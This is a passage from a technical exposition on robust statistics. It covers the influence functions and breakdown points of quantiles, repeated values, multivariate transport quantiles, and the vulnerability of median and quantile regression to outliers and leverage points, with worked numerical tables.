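| 5% | 0.338 | 0.256 | −0.0294 | −0.0285 |
| 9% | 1.009 | 0.462 | −0.0544 | −0.0513 |
| 10% | no limit | 0.513 | −0.0609 | −0.0570 |

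When high outliers make up 10% of the data, the equation requires $F(q) = 1$. All the good data then lie at or below the 0.9-quantile, which lands on the outliers, wherever they are. Nagy gives the general breakdown point as the smaller of $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. With 10% low outliers, the linear approximation is still only 6% off, because low outliers don't break the 0.9-quantile until they make up 90% of the data.

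The approximation falls short for high outliers for two reasons, which we can see by carrying the expansion one term further. With $\Delta_1 = \varepsilon\tau/f(q_\tau)$ for the linear shift,

$$U - q_\tau \approx \Delta_1 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{f'(q_\tau)}{f(q_\tau)}\,\Delta_1^2 .$$

The term $\varepsilon\Delta_1$ appears because the good data now make up only $1-\varepsilon$ of the mixture, so the quantile has to move past slightly more of them than the derivative predicts. The last term involves $f'$, the slope of the density. In the upper tail the density falls as the quantile moves out, so the quantile has to move farther each time to pass the same share of the data. *What we talk about when we talk about influence functions* derives the same term for leaving out one observation.

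At 1% contamination, the linear approximation underestimates the shift of the 0.9-quantile by 0.0023. The share term accounts for 0.0005 of this and the density term for 0.0017. The density term vanishes at the median because the normal density is flat there, so the linear approximation of the median's shift, 0.01253, is only about 1% below the exact value, 0.01266.

### The jump at the quantile

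As $y$ crosses $q_\tau$ from below, the influence jumps from $-(1-\tau)/f(q_\tau)$ to $\tau/f(q_\tau)$. At $q_\tau$ itself the influence is zero, because $q_\tau$ lies between $L$ and $U$ for every $\varepsilon$, so adding mass there does not move the quantile. The usual formula, with $\mathbf{1}\{y \le q_\tau\}$ in the numerator, assigns the lower value to this single point, which is harmless.

The jump makes the local-shift sensitivity infinite, since the influence changes by $1/f(q_\tau)$ at a single point. In the exact calculation the jump becomes a steep ramp. If 1% of standard normal data slides from −0.0127 to 0.0127, the median coincides with the sliding points and moves one unit for each unit they move, while the mean moves 0.01 units. The median is a hundred times as sensitive as the mean to this small movement, but it shifts by only 0.025 in total.

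Small errors in every observation also affect a quantile less than an infinite sensitivity suggests. If no observation changes by more than $h$, no quantile changes by more than $h$, because the value at each position in the ordered list changes by at most $h$. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.1 can't shift a quantile by more than 0.05.

Coarse rounding can shift the median more than the mean. Suppose that the data are normal with centre 0.4 and standard deviation 1, and that we record them to the nearest whole number. Since 54% of the data are below 0.5, more than half of the records are 0 or less, and the median is 0. The mean of the records is still almost exactly 0.4, because upward and downward rounding errors cancel. If the centre moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the median of the records goes from 0 to 1.

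Rounded data have no density, so the influence formula doesn't apply to them. Rounding clumps the values together, which makes the median inaccurate but also hard to move. If the centre is 0, the median of the rounded data stays at 0 until bad data far above it make up more than about 28% of the total.

### One observation at a time

A finite sample has a similar difficulty, because its distribution function also rises in jumps. *What we talk about when we talk about influence functions* uses 20 draws from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The sample's 0.8-quantile is 0.89, and removing one low observation raises it to 2.24. The density at the true quantile is 0.11, so the influence function predicts a rise of about $(0.2/0.11)/19 \approx 0.1$, far less than the actual rise of 1.35.

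The discrepancy arises because a sample quantile moves from one observation to the next. Under the convention used in the post, the 0.8-quantile of 20 values is the 16th in order. Removing any of the lowest 16 values moves the estimate to the old 17th value, a whole gap away, while removing any of the top four leaves it unchanged. The average gap at that position is roughly half a unit, and the gap in this sample happened to be wide.

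The post argues that the leave-one-out effect and the influence function coincide as the sample grows, using a substitution it describes as a little hand-waving. They do not coincide for a single observation. The gap between adjacent order statistics near $q_\tau$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the definition of the leave-one-out effect multiplies it by $n-1$. The product has a mean of about $1/f(q_\tau)$ and a standard deviation of the same size, so it keeps varying from sample to sample however large $n$ is.

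The distance is close to the prediction when the quantile passes many observations, because wide and narrow gaps average out. It typically differs from the prediction by about a third when the quantile passes 9 observations, as in the sample of 1,000 above, and by about 3% when the quantile passes 900.

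## How large is the limit, and when is it too large to help?

For the median of normal data, the cap $\max(\tau, 1-\tau)/f(q_\tau)$ is only 1.25 standard deviations. The density $f(q_\tau)$ can be much smaller if the quantile lies in a tail or in a gap between clusters of data. The influence is still bounded, but the bound may be too large to give much protection against outliers.

### Quantiles far out in the tail

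The 0.99-quantile of the standard normal distribution is 2.33, and the density there is 0.0267. A point above the quantile has influence $0.99/0.0267 \approx 37$ on it, and a point below has influence −0.38. A point at $y$ has influence $y$ on the mean, so a high outlier moves the mean more than it moves the 0.99-quantile only if it lies more than 37 standard deviations out. Normal observations practically never fall that far out, but typing errors can. An adult height of 170 cm entered as 1,700 is about 200 standard deviations out.

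Heavy tails make the cap much larger. Take the Pareto distribution, for which $P(Y > x) = x^{-\alpha}$ for $x \ge 1$. Its density is $\alpha x^{-\alpha-1}$, which is $\alpha/x$ times the probability of exceeding $x$. At the $\tau$-th quantile that probability is $1-\tau$, so $f(q_\tau) = \alpha(1-\tau)/q_\tau$, and the influence of a point above the quantile is

$$\frac{\tau\, q_\tau}{\alpha\,(1-\tau)}, \qquad q_\tau = (1-\tau)^{-1/\alpha} .$$

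A smaller $\alpha$ raises the limit by shrinking the denominator and by moving the quantile further out. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the limit is about 1.06 at the median and about 1,420 at $\tau = 0.99$.

| τ | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Standard normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.13 | 9 | 27.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 37.1 | 99 | 1,422 |
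| 0.999 | 0.999 | 297 | 999 | 66,600 |

The columns are in different units, so we compare them by how much the influence grows down each column. From the 0.99-quantile to the 0.999-quantile, the influence grows by a factor of 8 for the normal distribution, 10 for the exponential and 47 for the Pareto.

The mean of this Pareto distribution is 3, so a point has to exceed about 1,425 before it moves the mean more than it moves the 0.99-quantile. About one in 54,000 observations drawn from the distribution is that large.

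The influence is easier to judge as a proportion of the quantile. Dividing by $q_\tau$ gives $\tau/(\alpha(1-\tau))$, which is 66 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.99$. For a tail index of 2.7, roughly that of daily losses on the S&P 500, it is about 37. If 0.1% of such a loss series is false large losses, the estimated 0.99-quantile rises by nearly 4%. By the same formula the median rises by 0.04%, though the Pareto shape describes the middle of a loss distribution poorly.

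### Distributions that stop

The uniform column stays below 1 because the density is still 1 at the upper end of the distribution. Economists meet this case when they estimate a production frontier, the largest output a firm can get from a given amount of input. The plain estimate is the largest output among all firms that use no more than that input, and one wrongly recorded firm can ruin it. *Robust Nonparametric Frontier Estimators* (Daouia and Ruiz-Gazen, 2006) examines replacing this maximum with a high quantile of output among the same firms. As $\tau$ tends to 1, the cap tends to a finite limit if the density of output is positive and continuous up to the frontier. An estimate very close to the maximum can then resist outliers, although the maximum itself cannot.

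The condition on the density is easy to violate. One of the paper's examples spreads firms evenly over a triangle, with input $x$ between 0 and 1 and output between 0 and $x$. Among firms with input up to $x$, the density of output falls to zero as output approaches $x$. The cap is $\tau/(2x\sqrt{1-\tau})$ for $\tau$ above one half. At $x = 0.5$ it is 9.9 for the 0.99-quantile and 100 for the 0.9999-quantile. It grows without bound as $\tau$ approaches 1, but more slowly than the normal cap.

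Daouia and Ruiz-Gazen also compare the quantile with the expected maximum output of $m$ randomly chosen firms, another estimate just short of the frontier. Their table gives the expected maximum a sensitivity of $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ at $x = 0.25$ and $m = 30$, against 12.2 for the matching quantile. The first number cannot be right, because their own inequality limits it to 480 when no output exceeds 1. They seem to have used the formula for the distribution function beyond the point where it reaches 1. Correcting this gives about 380, which is still about 30 times the quantile's sensitivity.

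The real data cover 4,000 French post offices in 1994, with labour as the input and mail delivered as the output. Two offices stand far above the others. They had no visible effect on the estimated cap for the 0.99-quantile but strongly affected the cap for the 0.999-quantile. The 0.999-quantile is the largest output when the comparison group has fewer than 1,000 offices, and the two coincided at low labour inputs.

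One diagnostic estimates the cap at every input level for several values of $\tau$ and treats a sudden spike followed by a fall as a sign of an outlier. This works because the estimated cap depends on an estimated density, which outliers can distort, so a cap calculated from contaminated data is not a guaranteed limit.

### One per cent is enough

A bounded influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad data. The $\tau$-th quantile breaks down once high outliers reach a share $1-\tau$ of the data or low outliers reach a share $\tau$. For the 0.99-quantile, these limits are 1% for high outliers and 99% for low ones.

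The table shows the 0.99-quantile as high outliers approach 1%. The linear columns add $\varepsilon$ times the influence to the clean value.

| Share far above | Normal: exact | Normal: linear | Pareto, α = 1.5: exact | Pareto: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.33 | 2.33 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.37 | 2.36 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| 0.5% | 2.57 | 2.51 | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| 0.9% | 3.09 | 2.66 | 99.4 | 34.3 |
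| 1% | no limit | 2.70 | no limit | 35.8 |

The breakdown point is 1% for both distributions, but with 0.9% of the observations changed, the Pareto quantile has more than quadrupled and the normal one has risen by a third. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) proposes a measure that shows this difference. It is the smallest share of observations one must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. In a large sample, the most damaging way to raise a quantile is to move points from below it to far above it. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the observations this way turns the $\tau$-th quantile into the clean data's $(\tau+\varepsilon)$-th quantile.

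By this measure, raising the 0.99-quantile by half its value takes 0.98% of the observations for normal data and 0.46% for Pareto data with $\alpha = 1.5$. Moving a quantile of standard normal data by half a standard deviation takes 19% of the observations at the median, 6.3% at the 0.9-quantile and 0.76% at the 0.99-quantile.

The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove that the $j$-th smallest of $n$ values stays within the range of the good data when at most $\min(j-1,\,n-j)$ values are bad. With 1,000 observations, the 0.99-quantile is the 990th smallest, which tolerates ten bad values but no more. Ten enormous values still push it up to the largest good observation, so it is robust only in the formal sense that it stays within the range of the good data. With fewer than 100 observations, the 0.99-quantile is the sample maximum,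 and one bad value can make it arbitrarily large.

When errors or extreme values come mostly from one side, the breakdown point should be considered separately for each side. Adjieteh and Brazauskas (2026), in *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation*, fit models of insurance losses to 25 sample quantiles with levels between $a$ and $b$, and report a lower breakdown point of $a$ and an upper one of $1-b$. To describe the top fifth of losses, they suggest $a = 0.80$ and $b = 0.99$, so the fit tolerates false small losses in up to 80% of the data but false large losses in only up to 1%.

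Combining quantiles can lower the breakdown point further. For the ratio of the $p$-th to the $q$-th quantile of positive data, *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives a breakdown point equal to the smallest of $p$, $1-p$, $q$, $1-q$ and $|p-q|$. The last term is included because a share $|p-q|$ of bad data at a single well-chosen value makes both quantiles equal that value, so their ratio is 1 regardless of the good data. The 0.55- and 0.45-quantiles each have a breakdown point of 45%, but 10% contamination is enough to make their ratio meaningless.

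### Gaps in the middle of the data

The median's cap is usually low because the median tends to lie where the data are dense. The cap can be much higher when the data form two clusters of equal size, as measurements from two different machines might. Suppose half the observations are normal with mean −3 and half are normal with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. The median is 0, where the density is only 0.0044, so the cap is about 113. For a single normal distribution with the same variance, the cap would be about 4.

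If 1% of the data are bad and are at 10, the median moves by 0.68 and the mean by 0.10. At this share, the mean moves less than the median unless the bad points are more than 68 units out.

The influence function predicted a shift of 1.13, but the actual shift was 0.68. The tangent is steep because it is taken at 0, where the density between the two clusters is lowest. The density rises as the median moves away from 0, so each further step takes more bad data. The error grows quickly as the gap between the clusters widens.

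| Cluster centres | Cap for the median | 1% far above: linear | 1% far above: exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| both at 0 | 1.25 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| ±2 | 9.3 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| ±3 | 113 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| ±4 | 3,740 | 37 | 1.68 |
| ±5 | 336,000 | 3,360 | 2.68 |

For centres at ±5, the cap wrongly suggests that the median is useless. The exact shift is still large, since 1% of bad data moves the median more than halfway to the upper cluster, but even 10% moves it only to 3.78. The linear approximation therefore overestimates the shift in a gap between clusters, although it underestimates it in a tail.

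If the gap contains no data, the influence function doesn't exist. Suppose half the values are spread evenly between −3 and −2 and half between 2 and 3. Every number from −2 to 2 is then a median, and we take 0 by convention. Even a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of high outliers moves the median to just above 2. The shift stays near 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the shift divided by $\varepsilon$ grows without limit.

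An analyst usually has the contaminated data and wants to know where the clean median could be. *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* shows that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the observed distribution is bad, the clean median can lie anywhere between the observed distribution's $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ quantiles. For $\varepsilon = 10\%$ these are the 0.45- and 0.55-quantiles. If the observed data look standard normal, the range is −0.13 to 0.13. If they look like the two clusters at ±3, it is −1.72 to 1.72. This calculation requires no density estimate and stays valid even when the tangent is a very poor approximation.

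### Repeated values

The median's influence function can be zero everywhere when many observations share exactly the same value. Daily rainfall and yearly insurance claims, for example, often contain a large proportion of zeros. If 60% of the values are zero and the rest are positive, the median is zero, and a small share of contamination at any point leaves it at zero.

High outliers start to move the median only when the zeros make up less than half of the total:

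$$0.6\,(1-\varepsilon) < 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon > \tfrac16 .$$

When more than one sixth of the data are bad, the median is positive, and its shift depends on how the positive values are distributed. If they are exponential with mean 1, the median is 0.06 when 20% of the data are bad and 0.88 when 40% are.

The protection depends on how far the quantile's level is from the edge of the block of equal values. The zeros cover every level up to 0.6. The 0.59-quantile is therefore zero, but it leaves zero once high outliers make up more than 1.7% of the data, because $0.6(1-\varepsilon)$ then falls below 0.59. The 0.6-quantile has no margin. If no insurance claim is smaller than 500, any contamination from above moves that quantile from 0 to at least 500, so its influence is infinite, while the influence at the 0.59-quantile is zero.

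### Single points in finite samples

Deleting the 9 from the sample 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 lowers both the mean and the median from 5 to 4. The median falls as much as the mean here because the gap between 3 and 5 is large enough, and the size of that gap is partly due to chance.

This chance variation does not average out as the sample grows, as with the 0.8-quantile of the Cauchy draws. In *Limit behavior of the empirical influence function of the median*, Croux (1998) concluded that the median is less robust to single outliers than people commonly believe.

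With an odd number $n$ of observations, deleting one above the median moves the median down by half the gap to its lower neighbour. Deleting one below moves it up by half the gap to its upper neighbour. In a large sample the two gaps behave like independent exponential variables, and $n$ times the average shift equals the cap. An exponential variable exceeds its mean 37% of the time, so either deletion alone moves the median by more than the cap predicts in 37% of samples. Deleting from the side opposite the wider gap causes the larger shift, which exceeds the predicted value in 60% of samples and is more than twice that value in 25%.

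This matters little for most large samples. With 1,001 standard normal observations, the cap predicts a shift of 0.00125, and five times that is still negligible. When several points change, *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) proves that, for any data, altering $k$ values of an odd-sized sample can't move the median beyond its $k$-th neighbour on either side. This limit allows a large shift when that neighbour is far away. With 51 readings near −5 and 50 near 5, altering a single reading can move the median by about 10, from one cluster to the other, while the mean moves by about 0.1.

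Fitted lines can jump in the same way. In *Sensitivity Analysis of M-Estimates*, Víšek (1996) invented 12 points, roughly half along a rising diagonal and half along a falling one, and fitted a line by minimising absolute errors. The slope is 1.0 with all 12 points and −0.8 without the point (0.5, 0.5). The deleted point lay exactly on the original fitted line, so it was not an outlier. With all 12 points, the absolute errors total 10.00 for the rising line and 10.09 for the falling line. Deleting the point leaves the rising line's total unchanged but reduces the falling line's to 8.99.

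Real data can show a milder version. Víšek refitted a data set on engine knock, with 16 cases, after removing one of them. The coefficient on the air/fuel ratio fell from 2.47 to 1.50 when the fit minimized absolute errors, but only from 1.79 to 1.64 with Huber's estimator. Víšek attributes the difference to the shape of $\psi$. When $\psi$ is continuous, as Huber's is, the largest effect of one deletion is proportional to the gross-error sensitivity, apart from an error that vanishes in large samples. The median's $\psi$ has a jump, so the effect can be much larger. Víšek advises against discontinuous $\psi$-functions, which would rule out every quantile. That is too strict for someone who wants to estimate a quantile, but it is a fair warning about using the median merely as a safer mean.

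### More than one dimension

Points in a plane have no natural order, so there's no single way to define their quantiles. One definition, based on optimal transport, matches a reference distribution, such as points spread evenly over a disc, to the data so that the average squared distance between matched points is as small as possible. The data's quantile at a position $z$ in the disc is the point matched to $z$, and the point matched to the disc's centre serves as a median. In one dimension, with a reference spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives the ordinary quantile.

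In $d \ge 2$ dimensions, a bad point's influence on a transport-based quantile is limited when the point is far from the quantile but unbounded as it gets close. González-Sanz, Sheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Influence Function of Transport-based Quantiles* that the influence grows like $1/r^{d-1}$, where $r$ is the point's distance from the quantile, measured after mapping both back to the reference.

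This happens because moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the data to the bad point adds about $\varepsilon$ of probability to a sphere around it, so the quantiles on the sphere's surface must shift inward to compensate. The shift is $\varepsilon$ spread over the surface, whose area shrinks like $r^{d-1}$ as the radius $r$ decreases. In one dimension, the surface is two points at any radius, so near and far points have the same influence.

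For data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, González-Sanz and colleagues give a formula for the influence on the median. Its size for a bad point at distance $r$ from the centre is $\frac{1}{d}\left(r^{1-d} + (d-1)\,r\right)$.

| Distance of the bad point | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.05 | 33.4 |
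| 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 3,333 |

The actual shifts are modest, because a quantile pulled towards a bad point can't overshoot it. The paper also solves the case where the bad points sit at the centre of the ball. Every quantile within a distance $\varepsilon^{1/d}$ of the centre moves onto them, and that distance is the largest shift anywhere. With 1% bad data it is 0.01 in one dimension, 0.1 in two and 0.22 in three. When $d$ is 2 or more, the ratio of this shift to $\varepsilon$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and this is all that the infinite influence means. Other work has found that transport quantiles can have a high breakdown point, so they are nearly the reverse of the one-dimensional 0.99-quantile, which has bounded influence but breaks down at 1% bad data.

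The unbounded influence does reduce precision. Its square has an infinite average, so the usual variance formula fails. The paper conjectures that the error of a transport quantile shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ in $d \ge 3$ dimensions, instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. It reports simulations of the three-dimensional median, repeated 1,000 times at each of four sample sizes up to 16,000. At the largest size, the medians were clearly not normally distributed, and a test did not reject the conjectured form. The theorem assumes that the data lie in a bounded region with a density nowhere close to zero, and that the bad point is inside that region, so it does not cover heavy-tailed data.

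The singularity comes from this definition, and not all multivariate medians have it. Tukey's median is the point that maximizes the smallest share of the data in any half-space containing it. Chen and Tyler (2002), in *The influence function and maximum bias of Tukey's median*, derived its influence function and the largest shift that contamination can cause, and found it highly robust by both measures.

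Geometric quantiles, which minimise a tilted version of the average distance to the data, have a level $\beta$ that runs from 0 at the median towards 1 at the extremes. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) extends them to certain curved spaces and finds a breakdown point of $(1-\beta)/2$ in large samples. On a line, $\beta = 0.98$ corresponds to the 0.99-quantile, and the formula gives its usual breakdown point of 1%. The breakdown point does not depend on the number of dimensions, so an extreme quantile is no more robust in higher dimensions.

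## Does the protection carry over from a single quantile to quantile regression?

The protection carries over only in part. A wrong outcome can move a fitted quantile line by only a limited amount, as with a single quantile, but a wrong predictor value can move the line without limit, because quantile regression's estimating condition depends on the size of the predictor but not the size of the residual.

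### The two influence functions

Let $X$ be the vector of predictors, with a 1 as its first entry if the line has an intercept, so the prediction is $X'\beta$. The contaminating point now consists of a predictor vector $x$ and an outcome $y$.

In the population, OLS solves $E[X(Y - X'\beta)] = 0$. If we move a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to $(x, y)$, the new solution $\beta + \Delta$ satisfies

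$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E[X(Y - X'\beta - X'\Delta)] + \varepsilon\, x\,(y - x'\beta - x'\Delta) = 0 .$$

The expectation equals $-E[XX']\Delta$, because the part without $\Delta$ is zero. For small $\varepsilon$ the leading terms are $-E[XX']\Delta + \varepsilon x(y - x'\beta) \approx 0$, so

$$IF_{OLS}(x,y) = E[XX']^{-1}\, x\,(y - x'\beta) .$$

Quantile regression solves $E[X(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Y \le X'\beta_\tau\})] = 0$. Among cases with predictors $X$, the share of outcomes at or below a trial line $X'b$ is $F(X'b \mid X)$. Moving the coefficients by $\Delta$ raises that share by about $f(X'\beta_\tau \mid X)\,X'\Delta$, where $f(\cdot \mid X)$ is the density of outcomes at that $X$. The average therefore falls by $D\Delta$, and the same steps give

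$$IF_\tau(x,y) = D^{-1} x\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x'\beta_\tau\}\big), \qquad D = E\big[f(X'\beta_\tau \mid X)\,XX'\big] .$$

If $X$ is the constant 1, these reduce to the influence functions of the mean and the $\tau$-th quantile. If the density at the line has the same value $f$ for every $X$, then $D = f\,E[XX']$, and the quantile formula is the OLS formula with the residual replaced by $\tau/f$ above the line and $-(1-\tau)/f$ below it.

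In the influence functions of both least squares and quantile regression, the predictor vector $x$ multiplies a term that depends on the outcome. That term is bounded only for quantile regression, and $x$ is unbounded in both.

Printed versions of the quantile formula need checking. *Optimal Sub-sampling with Influence Functions* (Ting and Brochu, 2017) gives the correct function for OLS, but its quantile version has an extra factor $1/[\tau(1-\tau)]$, which is 4 at the median, and lacks the minus sign for points below the line. By that formula, a low outlier would push the line up, and the average influence over the clean data is $2D^{-1}E[X]$ instead of zero. These errors don't affect the paper's application, which draws a subsample by keeping each observation with a probability proportional to the length of its influence vector, because a common factor or a sign doesn't change those probabilities.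 In the paper's experiments on 45,730 rows, this method needed a third to a half as many observations as uniform sampling to reach the same error.

### Vertical outliers and leverage points

A vertical outlier has an extreme outcome but ordinary predictor values, and a leverage point has extreme predictor values. *Fast Robust Regression via Orthogonal Block Updates* (2026) describes points with both extreme outcomes and extreme predictor values as the most damaging outliers and the hardest to control. A leverage point can also be harmless, or "good", when it lies close to the line that fits the other data. In the stackloss data, 21 days of records from a chemical plant, *Robust Regression Examples* classifies case 4 as a vertical outlier, cases 1, 3 and 21 as bad leverage points, and case 2 as a good leverage point.

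To compare the two kinds of outlier, suppose that a single predictor and the noise are both standard normal, that the true line passes through the origin, and that 1% of the data sits at one point. The influence on the slope is $x$ times the residual for OLS and $\pm 1.25x$ for median regression (quantile regression at $\tau = 0.5$). We can also solve the contaminated equations exactly. If the bad points lie a height $r$ above the true line, the OLS slope is wrong by

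$$\frac{\varepsilon\, x\, r}{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon x^2} .$$

The median-regression slope is wrong by $s/\sqrt{1-s^2}$ with $s = 1.253\,\varepsilon x/(1-\varepsilon)$, as long as the bad points stay above the fitted line.

| Predictor value of the bad 1% | Height above the true line | Slope error, OLS | Slope error, median regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.013 |
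| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 19 | 0.82 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 13 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 |

In the first five rows, raising the bad points further would not change the median-regression slope. In the last row, the median-regression line passes exactly through the bad points. If we raise them to a height of a million, the median-regression slope error becomes 10,000, slightly worse than the 9,902 for OLS. The influence function does not capture this effect, since it predicts a slope error of only 1.25 at $x = 100$ whatever the height.

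The change happens at a predictor value of about 79 because of the form that median regression takes when the line has no intercept.

### A weighted median of slopes

With one predictor and no intercept, median regression chooses the slope $b$ that minimises $\sum |y_i - b x_i|$. Taking $|x_i|$ out of each term gives

$$\sum |x_i|\,\left|\frac{y_i}{x_i} - b\right| .$$

Each ratio $y_i/x_i$ is the slope of the line from the origin through one point, and the estimate is a weighted median of these slopes, with weights $|x_i|$. If we sort the ratios and add up their weights in that order, the estimate is the ratio at which the running total passes half the sum of all the weights.

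The five points (1, 2.3), (2, 4.2), (3, 5.7), (4, 8.0) and (5, 11.0) have ratios y/x of 2.3, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2, and their weights add up to 15. The two smallest ratios, 1.9 and 2.0, have weights 3 and 4, which add up to 7, just under half the total. The next ratio, 2.1, has weight 2 and brings the sum to 9, so the slope is 2.1. The table shows what happens when we record the last point wrongly.

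| Last point recorded as | OLS slope | Median-regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 11), correct | 2.09 | 2.1 |
| (5, 11,000) | 1,001 | 2.1 |
| (9, 11) | 1.43 | 1.9 |
| (50, 11) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The other four weights add up to 10. If the recorded predictor value is above 10, the last point has more than half the total weight, and the line has to pass through it. A misplaced decimal point is enough to push the value past 10. In the earlier example, 1% of the data at a predictor value of 79 also has half the total weight, because the average of $|x|$ in the good data is 0.8.

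Outliers can move other quantile lines more easily than the median line. If the predictors are all positive, the slope of the $\tau$-th quantile line is the weighted $\tau$-quantile of the ratios, so a group of points with high ratios can move the line arbitrarily far once it holds more than a share $1-\tau$ of the weight. In the five-point example, a wrong outcome at any one point with a predictor value of 2 or more can do this to the 0.9-quantile line, even if the predictor is correct.

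### How many bad outcomes are enough?

Suppose first that every predictor value is correct. The most damaging outcomes to corrupt are those with the largest predictor values, because they hold the most weight. If the predictors are equally spaced between 0 and 1, the largest share $k$ of them holds a share $1 - (1-k)^2$ of the total weight. This reaches one half at

$$k = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.293 .$$

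*Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and their Breakdown Points* (He, Jureckova and colleagues, 1988) showed that the breakdown point of median regression depends on the predictor values, even when only the outcomes can be bad. This corrected a common belief, stated by Donoho and Huber in 1983, that the breakdown point in that case is one half.

The same reasoning covers other predictors.

| Predictor values, no intercept | Share of bad outcomes that breaks median regression |
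|---|---|
| All the same size | 50% |
| Equally spaced on 0 to 1 | 29% |
| Normal, mean 0 | 24% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 1.6% |

With a heavy-tailed predictor, a few genuine observations hold much of the weight, so bad outcomes at those few observations can break the fit. For the $\tau$-th quantile with equally spaced predictors, high outliers break the fit when their share reaches $1 - \sqrt{\tau}$, which is 5.1% at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.5% at $\tau = 0.99$. Both figures are about half the breakdown point of the corresponding single quantile.

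With an intercept, the line can pivot about any point. Each observation's weight is then its distance from the pivot, and the worst pivot determines the breakdown point. For equally spaced predictors, the worst pivot is a quarter of the way along their range. The highest quarter of the predictor values then accounts for exactly half the total distance, so bad outcomes in 25% of the data are enough to break the fit. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, prove that median regression with an intercept has a breakdown point of at most about a quarter. This confirms the limit that Morgenthaler and Ellis (1992) gave in *Leverage and breakdown in L1 regression*.

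A design with half the observations at each end of the predictor's range also reaches this limit. The fitted line passes through the median of each group, and corrupting either median requires corrupting half of its group, which is a quarter of all the data.

For several predictors, Mizera and Müller give the exact breakdown point. In a direction $g$, each observation has weight $|x_i'g|$, and the breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that holds at least half the total weight in some direction. Bad outcomes do the most damage when they all lie on a distant plane tilted in the direction $g$. Moving the fit towards that plane lowers the loss on the bad points and raises it on the good points, in proportion to their weights. Morgenthaler and Ellis saw that this count also helps identify leverage points, since an observation that holds half the weight in some direction can break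 the fit with a single bad outcome.

For the $\tau$-th quantile line with an intercept, there is also an upper limit on the share of enormous outcomes the line can resist. No more than a share $1-\tau$ of the observations can lie strictly above the fitted line. If more than that share of the outcomes become enormous, at least one of them must lie on or below the line, so the line has to go up with it.

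If predictor values can be wrong too, one bad row can move the quantile regression estimate arbitrarily far. Mizera and Müller put the breakdown point in this case at $1/n$, the same as for OLS, and this result applies to every M-estimator whose $\psi$ never decreases, including Huber's.

### Why the same method is called robust and fragile

Researchers in signal processing usually describe median regression as robust, while those in robust statistics often list it among methods that outliers can ruin. Flores, in *Robustness of ℓ1-Norm Estimation*, attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about where errors occur. In signal processing, the predictors often describe a known arrangement of sensors or a chosen set of wave shapes, so only the measured outcomes can contain errors.

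Flores also bounds the error before breakdown. If the good points keep at least a share $c$ of the total weight in every direction, the total absolute error in the fitted values is at most $2/(2c-1)$ times the total absolute noise in the good outcomes. This factor is 2.5 at $c = 0.9$, 10 at $c = 0.6$ and 100 at $c = 0.51$, so a fit that hasn't broken down can still be poor.

Another of Flores's results is too optimistic. For predictor vectors spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, Flores derives a breakdown point of about 30% in moderate dimensions, rising towards 50% as the number of predictors grows. It actually falls towards 24% or less, because with many predictors the weights $|x_i'g|$ in any fixed direction are close to those of a normal predictor, for which the 24% of points with the largest weights hold half the total. The 50% limit is right for large samples if the outliers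 occur at random, since a random 40% of the observations holds about 40% of the weight in every direction.

Flores also disputes the 25% limit, saying that it is the maximum for a single predictor and that people apply it more widely because they misread earlier work. Whether the limit holds depends on the intercept. Mizera and Müller proved it for models with an intercept and any number of predictors, but Flores's vectors on a sphere don't include an intercept.

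Textbooks often give figures without these conditions. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, say that median regression can tolerate about 29% bad data, without mentioning that this assumes correct, equally spaced predictors and no intercept. Their simulation has an intercept, and it adds a cluster of bad points at the lower right to 100 good points with a correlation of 0.9. Median regression stayed close to the good data's line with 30 bad points (23% of the total), but did no better than OLS with 75 (43%).

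### Small changes that move the line a long way

Even without outliers, an arbitrarily small change to some data sets can substantially change the fitted plane. Ellis (1998) studied these unstable data sets in *Instability of least squares, least absolute deviation and least median of squares*. For OLS, they are the data sets whose predictors are collinear, meaning that one predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. For median regression, the set of unstable data sets has at least as high a dimension as for OLS, and often a much higher one.

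With no intercept, the median-regression slope is the median of the ratios y/x, weighted by |x|. Two points at (5, 5) have ratio 1 and total weight 10, while the points (5, 15) and (4.9, 14.7) have ratio 3 and total weight 9.9, so the slope is 1. Changing (5, 15) to (5.2, 15) raises the second pair's weight to 10.1, and the slope jumps to 2.88. The OLS slope goes from 1.99 to 1.98.

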